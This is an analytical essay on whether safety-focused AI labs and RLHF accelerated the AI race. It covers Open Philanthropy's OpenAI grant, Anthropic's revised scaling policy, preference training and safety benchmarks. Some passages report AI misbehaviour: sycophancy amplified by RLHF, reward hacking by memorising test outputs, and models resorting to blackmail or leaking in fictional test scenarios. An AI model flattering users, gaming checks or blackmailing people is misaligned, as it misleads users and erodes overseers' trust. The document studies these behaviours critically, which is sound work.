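Part of the developers' case can be expressed in these terms. When no team knows any team's capability, the risk depends only on µ and on enmity multiplied by the number of teams. A third team raises that product by half, so the newcomer would have to reduce everyone's enmity by a third, from 0.5 to 0.33, to keep the risk the same. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Starting a new company with people from an existing one is the opposite of a merger, but the new company could still build trust and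 share discoveries.

### Where real companies differ

In the model, every team fears a disaster equally, whereas the developers' case rests mainly on some companies being more careful than others. Allowing for that difference strengthens the case for a newcomer, but only a little. Suppose two companies don't believe in the danger and keep their safety level at 0.2 whatever anyone else does, so the risk is 80%. A third company enters that is more careful but no more skilled, with µ at 0.8 as before. If it chooses a safety level of 0.5, it wins about 8% of the time and the risk falls to 78%. The lowest risk it can achieve is 77%, with a safety level of 0.4.

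To reduce the risk much further, a safety-focused newcomer would have to be more capable than its rivals as well as more careful, which means pushing the frontier. Even a slight reaction from rivals would erase the gain. If the newcomer's arrival leads them to cut their safety level from 0.2 to 0.17, the risk returns to 80%. This is only a variation on a simple model, but in it the newcomer's effect on risk depends heavily on whether rivals respond.

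The model also assumes that every increase in safety slows development by the same amount. In a forum discussion of the paper, *AI arms race*, a commenter objected that teams may need some kinds of safety for their AI to work at all. For example, customers won't buy a coding assistant that deletes their files. If a careful company finds an easy way to prevent that, its rivals can copy it without slowing down, and everyone is safer. The model leaves out this benefit, which may be the largest one a careful company offers.

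Real companies release new models every few months, earn money from them and learn from one another's accidents, rather than racing towards a single finish line. The number of teams can also change. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so the new team weakened an old one, at least for a while.

Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that companies may also avoid working together on safety because they fear antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Anthropic asked American regulators in 2024 to clarify what the law allows. OpenAI promises in its charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does. This would reduce the number of competing teams, as Armstrong and colleagues recommend, but it's unclear how OpenAI would decide whether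 a rival qualified.

Felstead agrees that competition could push companies into a race to the bottom, arguing from their incentives and their own statements. He does not measure how much any company has sped up another.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy acted on the developers' case early. OpenAI had approached it about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a larger grant of $30 million in general support over three years, with a seat on OpenAI's board for Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky. He and one other board member would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work.

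Open Philanthropy (2017) based its case for the OpenAI grant on the partnership that came with it, though it would have expected general support to do some good on its own. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy thought a few companies at the front of AI research would be essential for reducing the risks. If very powerful AI arrived within 20 years, it expected OpenAI to have far more influence than groups that only worked on risk.

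Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. OpenAI staff reviewed the explanation before Open Philanthropy published it.

People have argued about the grant in online forums ever since, usually with little evidence about OpenAI's speed. One critic pointed out that OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, a quarter of its expenses. That would put its total spending near $32 million, so $10 million a year was a lot of money to it. Defenders answered that the grant was never meant to speed up OpenAI, and that the many people who went to work on its models had sped it up far more than $30 million could. Both points seem right. The grant may have mattered to OpenAI's pace for a year or two, but much less once the company was raising billions.

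The board seat was supposed to be the valuable part. In November 2023 the board fired Sam Altman, but he returned within days, and critics took this as proof that the seat had achieved very little. A defender replied that the failure was not obvious in advance, because people betting on the outcome at the time thought Altman might well stay out. Another commenter thought the main mistake was losing influence on the board. Karnofsky had left it in 2021, when his wife helped to start Anthropic, and by early 2024 the directors most concerned about AI safety seemed to be gone too.

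Critics also said that the grant made OpenAI look safer than it was and encouraged people who worried about AI to take jobs there. This is the most plausible way that $30 million could have had a large effect, since engineers are scarcer than money and a respected charity's approval might reassure them. It is also the hardest to check, because someone would have to find out why people joined.

Open Philanthropy planned to review its OpenAI grant yearly, with a deeper review after three years. One of its questions was whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did. The list did not include whether the grant changed what OpenAI's competitors did, which an outsider would also want to know.

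### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Until 2026, Anthropic could tell critics that it would stop before the race became too dangerous. It described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

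Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem, in which each party does worse by acting responsibly alone. It says that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive put it more bluntly, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

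Anthropic now promises to delay development in only two situations, both involving models so capable that they could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
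- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither promise covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is the situation that worries the critics. The first promise also resembles the model's public-information case, in which a leader is as careful as its lead allows.

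Opinions differ on how much Anthropic gave up. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the policy had always allowed for revision if other developers made no similar commitments. But in a reply on the forum LessWrong, one person recalled Anthropic employees telling him that the policy was an explicit commitment, unlike any vaguer promises not to push the frontier of AI, and that he should hold the company to it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the change as going back on previous commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous.

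Williams and Freund found the first version's exception very narrow, since Anthropic could loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards catastrophe. The second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards whenever a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so losing the promise worried them less than it worried others. They also thought the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards. They first reacted negatively, but came to prefer honesty about the limits to a promise that Anthropic would not keep.

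They worry that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. If Anthropic's example persuaded 11 companies to adopt frameworks, it could also persuade some of them to weaken theirs.

The revision shows that a company whose founders put safety first decided that competition made a binding promise too burdensome, as critics had predicted. It isn't evidence that Anthropic sped anyone up. But Anthropic's explanation creates a problem for its own case. If rivals' speed affects how careful Anthropic can be, then Anthropic's speed presumably affects how careful they can be. Anthropic's defenders can answer that some rivals don't believe in the risks and would race anyway, but this can hardly be true of all of them.

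Anthropic later clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This was narrower than a pause in development, but it went further than the two promises required.

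Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One day's trading proves little, and the shares may have risen for other reasons. But if investors reward caution, slowing down costs a company less than the racing model assumes, and less than Anthropic argued in February.

### Why Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy for almost seven years and led the team that investigated the beliefs behind its AI funding. In November 2025 he left to help Anthropic design the character and values of Claude, its AI model. He explains his reasons and doubts at unusual length in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025).

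He thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world because a frontier company can do useful things that others can't, such as studying alarming behaviour in the best models, pushing for sensible regulation and setting an example of how to test for danger. He judges that these benefits outweigh Anthropic's contribution to the race, and he feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic.

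His footnotes weaken each part of this. The comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, and he suspects that leaving this out could mislead people, because the company has absorbed so much of the safety community's talent. He is also wary of arguments that rely on Anthropic doing the right thing when it would badly hurt the business. He believes its researchers have sped up AI progress in the past, citing Amodei's work on early GPT models at OpenAI. He adds that Anthropic once took costly steps to avoid pushing the frontier but no longer follows that policy.

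He concludes that Anthropic is good on balance, though he is "less sure than I'd like to be". He also thinks the answer doesn't settle whether he should work there, since a person can do good inside a harmful institution. That reasoning makes sense for someone choosing a job, but a funder or government deciding whether to support such a company can't set the question aside as easily.

Carlsmith puts the probability that advanced AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and thinks that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. In his view, the benefits don't currently justify it, so the only viable reason to build superintelligence is that somebody else might do it anyway. He doesn't think Anthropic should shut down on its own, because some competitors would continue regardless, but he thinks a time may come when it should drop out of the race. One reader thought the post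 fully justified turning down the job.

In an interview, Karnofsky said, speaking for himself, that he would want to stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask whether stopping would persuade governments and other companies to act, or whether they would laugh and carry on. So a careful company's decision to leave the race depends partly on how it expects rivals to react, and uncertainty about their reaction is also what makes its decision to enter so hard to judge.

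Another commenter asked why someone whose work might show that a model was unsafe should own shares in the company selling it. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real conflict of interest, especially for decisions as costly as leaving the race. He decided to accept the shares for now, partly because he could give some of the money away and partly for his own security and family, and to keep thinking about it. Others suspected that having all your friends and colleagues believe in the company distorts judgement more than shares do.

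Carlsmith's doubts are evidence that the question is not taboo. Communications staff at both employers saw his post before he published it, and it criticizes Anthropic more harshly than most of its critics would. But his old team had a mandate to investigate Open Philanthropy's key beliefs about AI, and he lists a selection of its reports. They cover how soon powerful AI might come, how quickly it would improve, how much it would change the economy and how it could cause a catastrophe. None of them is about whether funding or founding a careful developer speeds up the others. The list is incomplete, and the team had plenty of other hard questions to answer. Still, the belief behind the $30 million grant was at least as important to the funder's strategy as some of the beliefs the team reported on.

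### How someone could measure the effect

Carlsmith relies on judgement, Armstrong and colleagues use a model, and Felstead reasons from incentives. The hypothetical team with a $600,000 budget would need data on what rivals actually did.

Researchers could start with release dates, listing every major model from OpenAI, Google and Meta with the time since the company's previous one and, where published, the time spent on safety testing. They could then check whether these companies sped up their releases, or tested for less time, after Anthropic entered their market or released a better model than theirs. Funding announcements, job adverts and public career histories would show whether money and staff moved as well.

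The main confounder is that many things speed up every company at once, such as cheaper chips, a published technique or investor enthusiasm. Anthropic launched Claude on 14 March 2023, the same day that OpenAI launched GPT-4. The dates alone don't show whether one company hurried because of the other or both finished at about the same time after the same boom.

Comparing products within the same companies would help show whether Anthropic sped up its rivals. OpenAI and Google sell chat and coding models, where they compete with Anthropic, and also image generators, where Anthropic has not been a serious rival. Suppose that after Anthropic arrived, the average time between their major chat models fell from ten months to six, while the time between their image models fell from ten to seven. Causes common to both would then explain about three of the four months cut from the chat schedule, and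 Anthropic could be responsible for the remaining one.

These numbers are invented, and the method could overestimate Anthropic's effect. If a company moved engineers from images to chat because Anthropic was catching up, its image models would come out more slowly, which would widen the gap between the two product lines. Chat and coding may also have sped up more because businesses pay more for them. The team could check whether the gap was already growing before Anthropic had a product, and whether it grew faster after particularly strong Anthropic releases.

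Staff are harder to study, because the team would have to know where Anthropic's employees would otherwise have gone. Public career histories show where they came from. The best comparison would be people who turned down an offer from Anthropic or narrowly missed getting one, but only Anthropic has that list. Former employees could fill some of the gaps. Carlsmith notes that Anthropic, like OpenAI, used to have secret non-disparagement agreements, but it has ended the practice and no longer enforces the old ones.

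The study would also need to count the benefits. For each safety measure that Anthropic introduced first, the team could record which rivals adopted it, how long they took and whether they were already working on it. If rivals sped up by a month but also adopted a safeguard two years earlier than they otherwise would have, the developers' case might still be right. Combining the speed-up and the safeguard into a single number would require judging how dangerous it is to have one month less to prepare, and people would disagree about that even with perfect data.

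The pause in Anthropic's releases allows a test in the other direction. If the company's speed pushes its rivals, they should feel less pressure while it holds back its new models, and they might spend longer testing their own. Other causes would affect the result here too, since several companies and governments were already discussing a slowdown in 2026. But a research team could write down its predictions now, before the next releases, for very little money.

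## Whether preference-based training mainly adds capability

People worried about AI may have sped up its development by founding careful companies, and also by inventing a safety technique that turned out to be good for business. Critics say preference-based training, which trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer, was such a technique. Safety researchers at OpenAI developed its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT.

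If the critics are right, some of what developers count as safety research is product development. Strauss and colleagues found that companies' safety papers concentrated on alignment and on testing models, so the companies' safety total might look noticeably smaller without work on preference-based training. A company that cites such work as evidence of caution would not welcome that finding.

### How the training works

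A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text, which doesn't make it good at following instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more story ideas, perhaps because web pages with one writing exercise often have several.

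The researchers, from OpenAI's alignment team, trained a version of GPT-3 called InstructGPT to do better. They worked in three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, many of which came from OpenAI's customers. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers.
2. Contractors ranked the model's own answers to the same prompt, four to nine at a time. The researchers fitted another model, the reward model, to these rankings. It takes a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score.
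3. The researchers trained the imitation model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

A ranking breaks down into pairs, so four ranked answers give six comparisons and nine give 36. To fit the reward model, the researchers made this quantity as small as possible on average over the pairs:

loss = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *w*) − *r*(*x*, *l*))

Here *x* is the prompt, *w* is the answer that the contractor ranked higher, *l* is the other answer and *r* is the reward model's score. The function σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. Suppose two answers score 1.2 and 0.2. Their difference is 1 and σ(1) is 0.73, so the reward model predicts that people will prefer the first answer about 73% of the time. The loss is 0.31 if the contractor preferred the first answer and 1.31 if the contractor preferred the second, in which case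 training pushes the two scores closer together. Only the difference matters, so scores of 5.2 and 4.2 would give the same prediction.

In the final step, the researchers trained the language model to make this quantity as large as possible on average:

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(*π*(*y* | *x*) / *π*₀(*y* | *x*))

Here *y* is an answer, *π* is the probability that the model now gives that answer, and *π*₀ is its probability before this step. β sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer becomes much more likely than it was before, the logarithm grows and cancels some of the reward.

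Suppose the answers that scored 1.2 and 0.2 are the only possible ones, and the model starts out giving them equally often. With β at 1, the best trade-off between score and penalty is to give the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. With β at 0.5 the figure is 88%, and with β at 0.1 it is almost 100%. A weak penalty therefore lets the model exploit the reward model's errors. The reward model will make some, because it only predicts the choices of particular contractors, who agreed with one another in less than three-quarters of comparisons.

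### What "adds capability" could mean

People who say that this training adds capability may mean any of three things:

- New ability: the model can now do something that no prompt would have got out of it before.
- Easier use: the model could already do it, but users needed skill or luck to make it happen.
- Commercial value: more people will pay for the model, which attracts investment and pays for more powerful models later.

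A model might translate into Welsh only if the prompt includes five sample translations, then do it without samples after preference-based training. It would have no new ability, but a Welsh council that would not have supplied the samples might now buy it.

Ease of use is also hard to separate from safety. Ouyang and colleagues call a model aligned if it acts in accordance with its user's intentions, and such a model will nearly always be easier to use. A critic can accept this and still think the training increases sales much more than it improves safety.

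### What OpenAI found with InstructGPT

Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a carefully chosen prompt that showed it how to follow instructions, that figure fell to 71%, so a good prompt could get some of the same benefit from the original model. They found that GPT-3 could also answer questions about computer code and write in French, but it needed more careful prompting than InstructGPT did. It answered one code question about half the time.

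Contractors even preferred the outputs of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model had surely not learned more than GPT-3, but it was better at doing what customers asked, and most of their requests were for things like writing text and brainstorming.

Preference-based training made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on standard tests of reading comprehension, common-sense reasoning and French-to-English translation. The researchers called this an "alignment tax" and reduced it by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training, but InstructGPT still lagged behind GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. This is strong evidence that the training did not add new abilities, at least for this model.

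The safety results were mixed. When a task required the model to use only the information it was given, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also did better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but no fewer without that request. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. It was also no less biased. The researchers had told contractors to put helpfulness first during training, and they wrote that the model's greatest limitation was perhaps its tendency to follow instructions even if harm could result.

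These results mostly support the view that preference-based training makes models easier to use, including for people who want harmful output. They also suggest commercial value, though the researchers didn't measure sales. Training InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, against 3,640 for GPT-3, and the researchers concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones. A safety researcher could read this as good news because it makes safety cheap, and an investor could read it as a reason to put more money into OpenAI.

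### Christiano's defence

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI until he left in early 2021, and was one of the OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy when it made its 2017 grant. His first project had impressive results. He had considered using artificial feedback for it, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use real people. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Christiano argues that the work was worth doing.

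He never thought RLHF would be enough. People struggle to judge the consequences of complicated actions, and an AI could behave well until it was powerful enough not to need their approval. But most researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so few were interested in what would go wrong if it worked. He built the simple version to get people working on the harder problems. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use many of the same parts.

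He considers several objections:

- RLHF makes AI more profitable and so speeds up dangerous progress. He replies that imitating good examples works nearly as well, and that companies would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. Holding it back would also hide how capable models were, which could lead to a more sudden jump later.
- RLHF hides bad behaviour without removing its cause. He replies that researchers can still train models without it and study those, and that developers who lacked RLHF would use cruder fixes.
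- RLHF makes models more dangerous than training them only to predict or imitate. He doubts this and thinks the question needs experiments.
- The whole approach of training AI on human judgements can't work. He says this would be a powerful objection if it were true, because most of the benefits he claims would disappear, but he doesn't find the arguments for it convincing.

He also warns against assuming that all progress on RLHF is progress on safety. He says a new project should have to show that it helps with an important kind of failure.

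### How much did ChatGPT owe to it?

Under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one commenter was baffled that Christiano could say this so soon after ChatGPT. The commenter thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. The commenter estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment.

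Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded because it was a free and convenient chat assistant, and because people had not noticed how good models had become. He expected that they would have noticed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He also objected that if every important influence on AI, such as OpenAI's existence or how it released GPT-3, got this much credit, the sum would far exceed the total variation in AI investment.

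The commenter estimated that total investment in AI was perhaps $200–500 billion a year and could vary by about half, or $100–250 billion. If successful products explained half of that variation, they accounted for $50–125 billion, and ChatGPT needed only 8–20% of that to reach $10 billion. Christiano had not realised that the commenter was defining investment so broadly and said he would probably accept an increase of 2–5%. He also corrected his own objection in the commenter's favour. The variances of independent causes add up, rather than their sizes, so a hundred such causes worth $10 billion each could together produce typical swings of only $100 billion.

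They still disagreed about how long powerful AI would have been delayed if ChatGPT had not been released. Christiano guessed one to four weeks. The commenter guessed eight to sixteen, because much of the new money would go to companies trying to build general AI and because ChatGPT might have made the race much worse. The commenter gave RLHF at least half the credit for ChatGPT, which would make RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks. Christiano later added a footnote guessing that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by "a few days".

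The main question is whether ChatGPT would have done as well with imitation alone. InstructGPT offers a partial test, since contractors preferred it 73% of the time to the version that had only imitated their written answers. Christiano instead compared text-davinci-002 with its successor, text-davinci-003, and had seen only modest differences between them. According to commenters, OpenAI trained the first to imitate the answers that human reviewers rated highest, and the second with full RLHF. Several commenters who had used both agreed that the bigger improvement came with the earlier model, though some suspected that the two models also differed in their training data.

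But text-davinci-002 also learned from people choosing the better answers. If it was nearly as good as its successor, that suggests the algorithm in the last step of RLHF mattered less than critics thought, but it doesn't show that preference-based training in general was unimportant. Some of the argument was therefore about what counts as RLHF.

Soon afterwards the commenter pointed to Bing Chat, which threatened some users in February 2023. The blogger Gwern had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, and the commenter thought this showed that RLHF made the difference between a product a company could sell and one it couldn't. Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, because it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Both were relying on Gwern's guesses about the training, so the example was weak evidence for either view. Another participant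 suggested that RLHF does little to improve a model's best answers but a lot to prevent terrible ones. That would explain why people testing models privately saw little difference while a company worried about headlines might see a big one.

Others questioned the claim that someone would have developed RLHF anyway. One argued that if this were true, developing it early brought no safety benefit either. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, so the benefit and the harm are both real and have to be weighed against each other. He found an argument about timing the most compelling one against his work. He had expected the more ambitious methods that build on RLHF to start working on fairly small models, and he was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. Safety researchers could perhaps have worked on something else while others developed RLHF. He thought the strongest case for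 harm concerned safety-minded people helping to train language models at all, which is again a concern about the race.

### What preference benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models, and a developer can advertise a better score as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), from the Center for AI Safety and several universities, tests whether common safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability. The title word means presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

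They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, and put all the tests on the same scale. They then found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. Each model's total on that combination was its capability score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. For example, the open model Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, and a tiny Qwen model scored −7.56.

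They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the same order, −100% means the reverse order, and 0% means no consistent relationship. Higher safety scores always mean safer behaviour here.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
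| MT-Bench | How highly an AI judge, designed to match human preferences, rates a model's answers | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which of two anonymous models people vote for | 62.1% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral judgements | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the answer the user favours | −66.8% |

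The 12 capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the two preference benchmarks behave much like additional capability tests. Ren and colleagues conclude that companies can improve their "alignment" scores without making models safer. The TruthfulQA result also weakens one of OpenAI's claims for InstructGPT, since a better score on that benchmark may be weak evidence of honesty.

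This is good evidence that people prefer more capable models, but much weaker evidence that training on preferences makes models more capable. Ren and colleagues compared existing models, which differ in size, data and much else, rather than training the same model with and without RLHF. Some of the best base models they tested, which had no chat training, scored higher on MT-Bench than many chat models, so general ability apparently mattered more to the score than the extra training. This is somewhat at odds with the tiny InstructGPT model beating GPT-3, though base models had improved a lot by 2024.

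Later work suggests caution about single correlations. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran four safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether another agent's recorded actions were unsafe. Models' average accuracy on safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with their scores on a knowledge test, but their accuracy on the safe records alone correlated at only 0.16. A model that called everything unsafe would get a higher headline score than five of the 21 real models.

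Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models were more likely to resort to blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios. The correlation between capability and safe behaviour was −0.44 with 21 models but only −0.16 with 40. They did not repeat the tests of preference benchmarks, so their results do not change Ren and colleagues' figures for MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. But those figures also come from a particular set of models, most of them now old, and could differ with another set.

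### Why people's preferences can make a model less truthful

Sycophancy is the clearest case where preference-based training works against safety. InstructGPT showed a similar problem when it was asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating and offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues attributed this to a shortage of training prompts with false assumptions.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, traced sycophancy to the human comparisons used to train the reward model. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model scores those answers higher, and the final step of training makes them more common. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief in 20% of its answers, and agreeing answers score 0.5 more than corrections. If β, the weight on the penalty for departing from the original model, is 1, the best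 trade-off between reward and penalty raises agreement to 29%. If β is 0.25, agreement rises to 65%. A model surer of its facts, which started out agreeing 1% of the time, would reach only 7% at the lower β.

A model can drift toward correction even when agreement wins most comparisons, because strong preferences count for more. In an invented example, people choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and choose the correction 99% of the time in the tenth. The reward model then slightly favours correction.

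Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong guess to each, and collected 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. They then scored all the answers with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on about 30–40% of the questions. Next, the researchers had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made the model more sycophantic on the questions where agreement scored higher, and more truthful on the others. A version of the model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic overall than the version that had learned only by imitation.

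Preference-based training can make a model more or less honest, depending on the question and on who compared the answers. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest change to the reward that would stop sycophancy from growing, which is to subtract points when the model agrees with a false belief. They have proved that this works in theory but haven't tested it. It also needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which people often express indirectly.

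*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that no amount of preference data can fix sycophancy because people picking the better of two answers will always partly reward agreement. More data of the same kind would only measure that bias more accurately. But the fix from Shapira and colleagues doesn't need more data, and the reward models they tested favoured corrections over agreement on most questions, so it seems too strong to conclude that sycophancy can't be fixed.

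Preference-based training is also not the only cause. Ren and colleagues found nearly the same correlation between capability and sycophancy in base models (−65.6%) as in chat models. Still, developers have an uncomfortable commercial incentive, since users may enjoy an assistant that agrees with them. Shapira and colleagues note that OpenAI (in 2025) and others have publicly blamed worse behaviour in released models on giving too much weight to short-term preferences.

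### The rise of automatically checked tasks

When Christiano wrote his defence, RLHF was the obvious way to train a model after it had learned to predict text. Developers now also train models on tasks whose answers a computer program can check. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives the formula for this training, which is the same as for RLHF except that a pass or fail replaces the reward model's score. The reward is 1 if a maths answer is correct or a piece of code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise.

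DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, is the standard example of training that may add new ability. According to *CAPE* (2025), DeepSeek showed that it could induce reasoning with rule-based rewards alone, without any preference learning. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds that this training taught the model to work through long chains of reasoning and check its own work. These skills are much better candidates for new ability than anything in the InstructGPT results.

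Checked tasks have practical advantages as well. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, points out that a checking program costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same answer. It is also hard to cheat if passing the check is the same as achieving the goal, but often it isn't. For example, a model could pass software tests by memorising the expected outputs and earn a reward for code that doesn't work.

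Preference-based training is still used for tasks that no program can check, such as judging whether advice is helpful. Even here, automatic checks have partly replaced it. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how researchers testing instruction-following have shifted from broad human judgements towards automatic checks on features such as length, format and required keywords. It also cites work in which training on those checks directly improved instruction-following.

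This evidence weakens the claim that preference-based training is the main source of new ability in recent models, at least in mathematics and programming. But the early RLHF work could still have contributed indirectly. Christiano writes that his colleagues had to build significant infrastructure for training language models at scale, and some of it may later have helped OpenAI train models on tasks with checkable answers. That is speculation, and DeepSeek's success suggests that training on such tasks did not depend on one company's tools.

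Researchers still dispute whether even training on tasks with checkable answers creates new ability. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) cites several papers on this, including one whose title questions whether reinforcement learning "really" gives models reasoning capacity beyond the base model's, and another whose title describes a popular algorithm for this training as amplifying existing capabilities. If they are right, the line between new ability and easier use of existing ability is hard to draw here too. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts before training and nine times in ten afterwards could count as either.

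### Who paid, and what is still missing

OpenAI paid for the InstructGPT research and benefited from the results. Christiano worked on RLHF as an OpenAI employee and defended that work two years after leaving. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, did much of the work on *Safetywashing*. Shapira and colleagues had grants from the National Science Foundation, the US Navy's research office, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute. Wang and colleagues describe themselves as independent researchers.

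The critical studies come from outside the companies, but OpenAI itself reported that models did worse on standard tests and produced more toxic outputs after preference-based training. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the claim that developers' interests keep such findings from being published. Publicly available models and reward models also let outside researchers run their studies without a developer's permission.

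The effect on commercial value is much harder for outsiders to study. A decisive experiment would train three versions of one base model at equal cost: one by imitation, one on preferences and one on tasks with checkable answers. Experts would search for the best prompt for each version, which would show whether it had gained new ability. Ordinary users would then try the same tasks without help. If only their results improved, the training had mainly made the model easier to use. Researchers could also test each version for sycophancy and willingness to help with harmful requests.

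A university team could do all of that with a modest open model. But the team could not find out how many customers would pay for each version, or whether those numbers had changed a company's investment plans. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, a forum summary of a 2023 paper, calls for more transparency about how companies use the method, so that auditors can consider the details. Companies compare versions of their products all the time, so a developer may already have most of the sales figures that Christiano and his critic were trying to guess.

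## Who independently assesses developers' safety frameworks

Most of the evidence on whether Anthropic or OpenAI follows its own safety rules is inside the company, so an outside assessor has to get access from the company or rely on what it publishes. A university, by contrast, can train a modest open model and test it without anyone's permission.

A developer might not want outsiders to assess its safety framework, because a finding that it broke the framework, or that the framework doesn't work, could delay a launch or worry customers. But a developer that expects to do well benefits from having an outsider confirm it, and several have invited outside assessors.

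### What an assessor has to do

Frameworks differ in detail, but most list the capabilities the company worries about, such as helping to make a biological weapon or automating AI research. They describe the tests for those capabilities, the level at which a capability requires extra precautions, and the precautions themselves. They also specify who makes the decisions and how the company may change the framework.

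Suppose a company promises that before it releases a model that could give an untrained person "substantial help" with a biological weapon, it will install filters that block such requests. An assessor of this promise has three jobs:

- Compare the text with good practice. Does the company define "substantial help", and what will it do if the filters fail? This takes only the published framework and something to compare it with, such as other companies' frameworks or the rules for chemical plants.
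- Check that the company kept to it. Did it test the final model or an earlier, weaker one? Did a manager overrule staff who thought the model was over the line? This takes dated test results, internal messages and private conversations with employees.
- Test whether the precautions work. The assessor tries to get past the filters, which takes permission to attack the model, a version without filters for comparison, and ideally records of what real users have tried.

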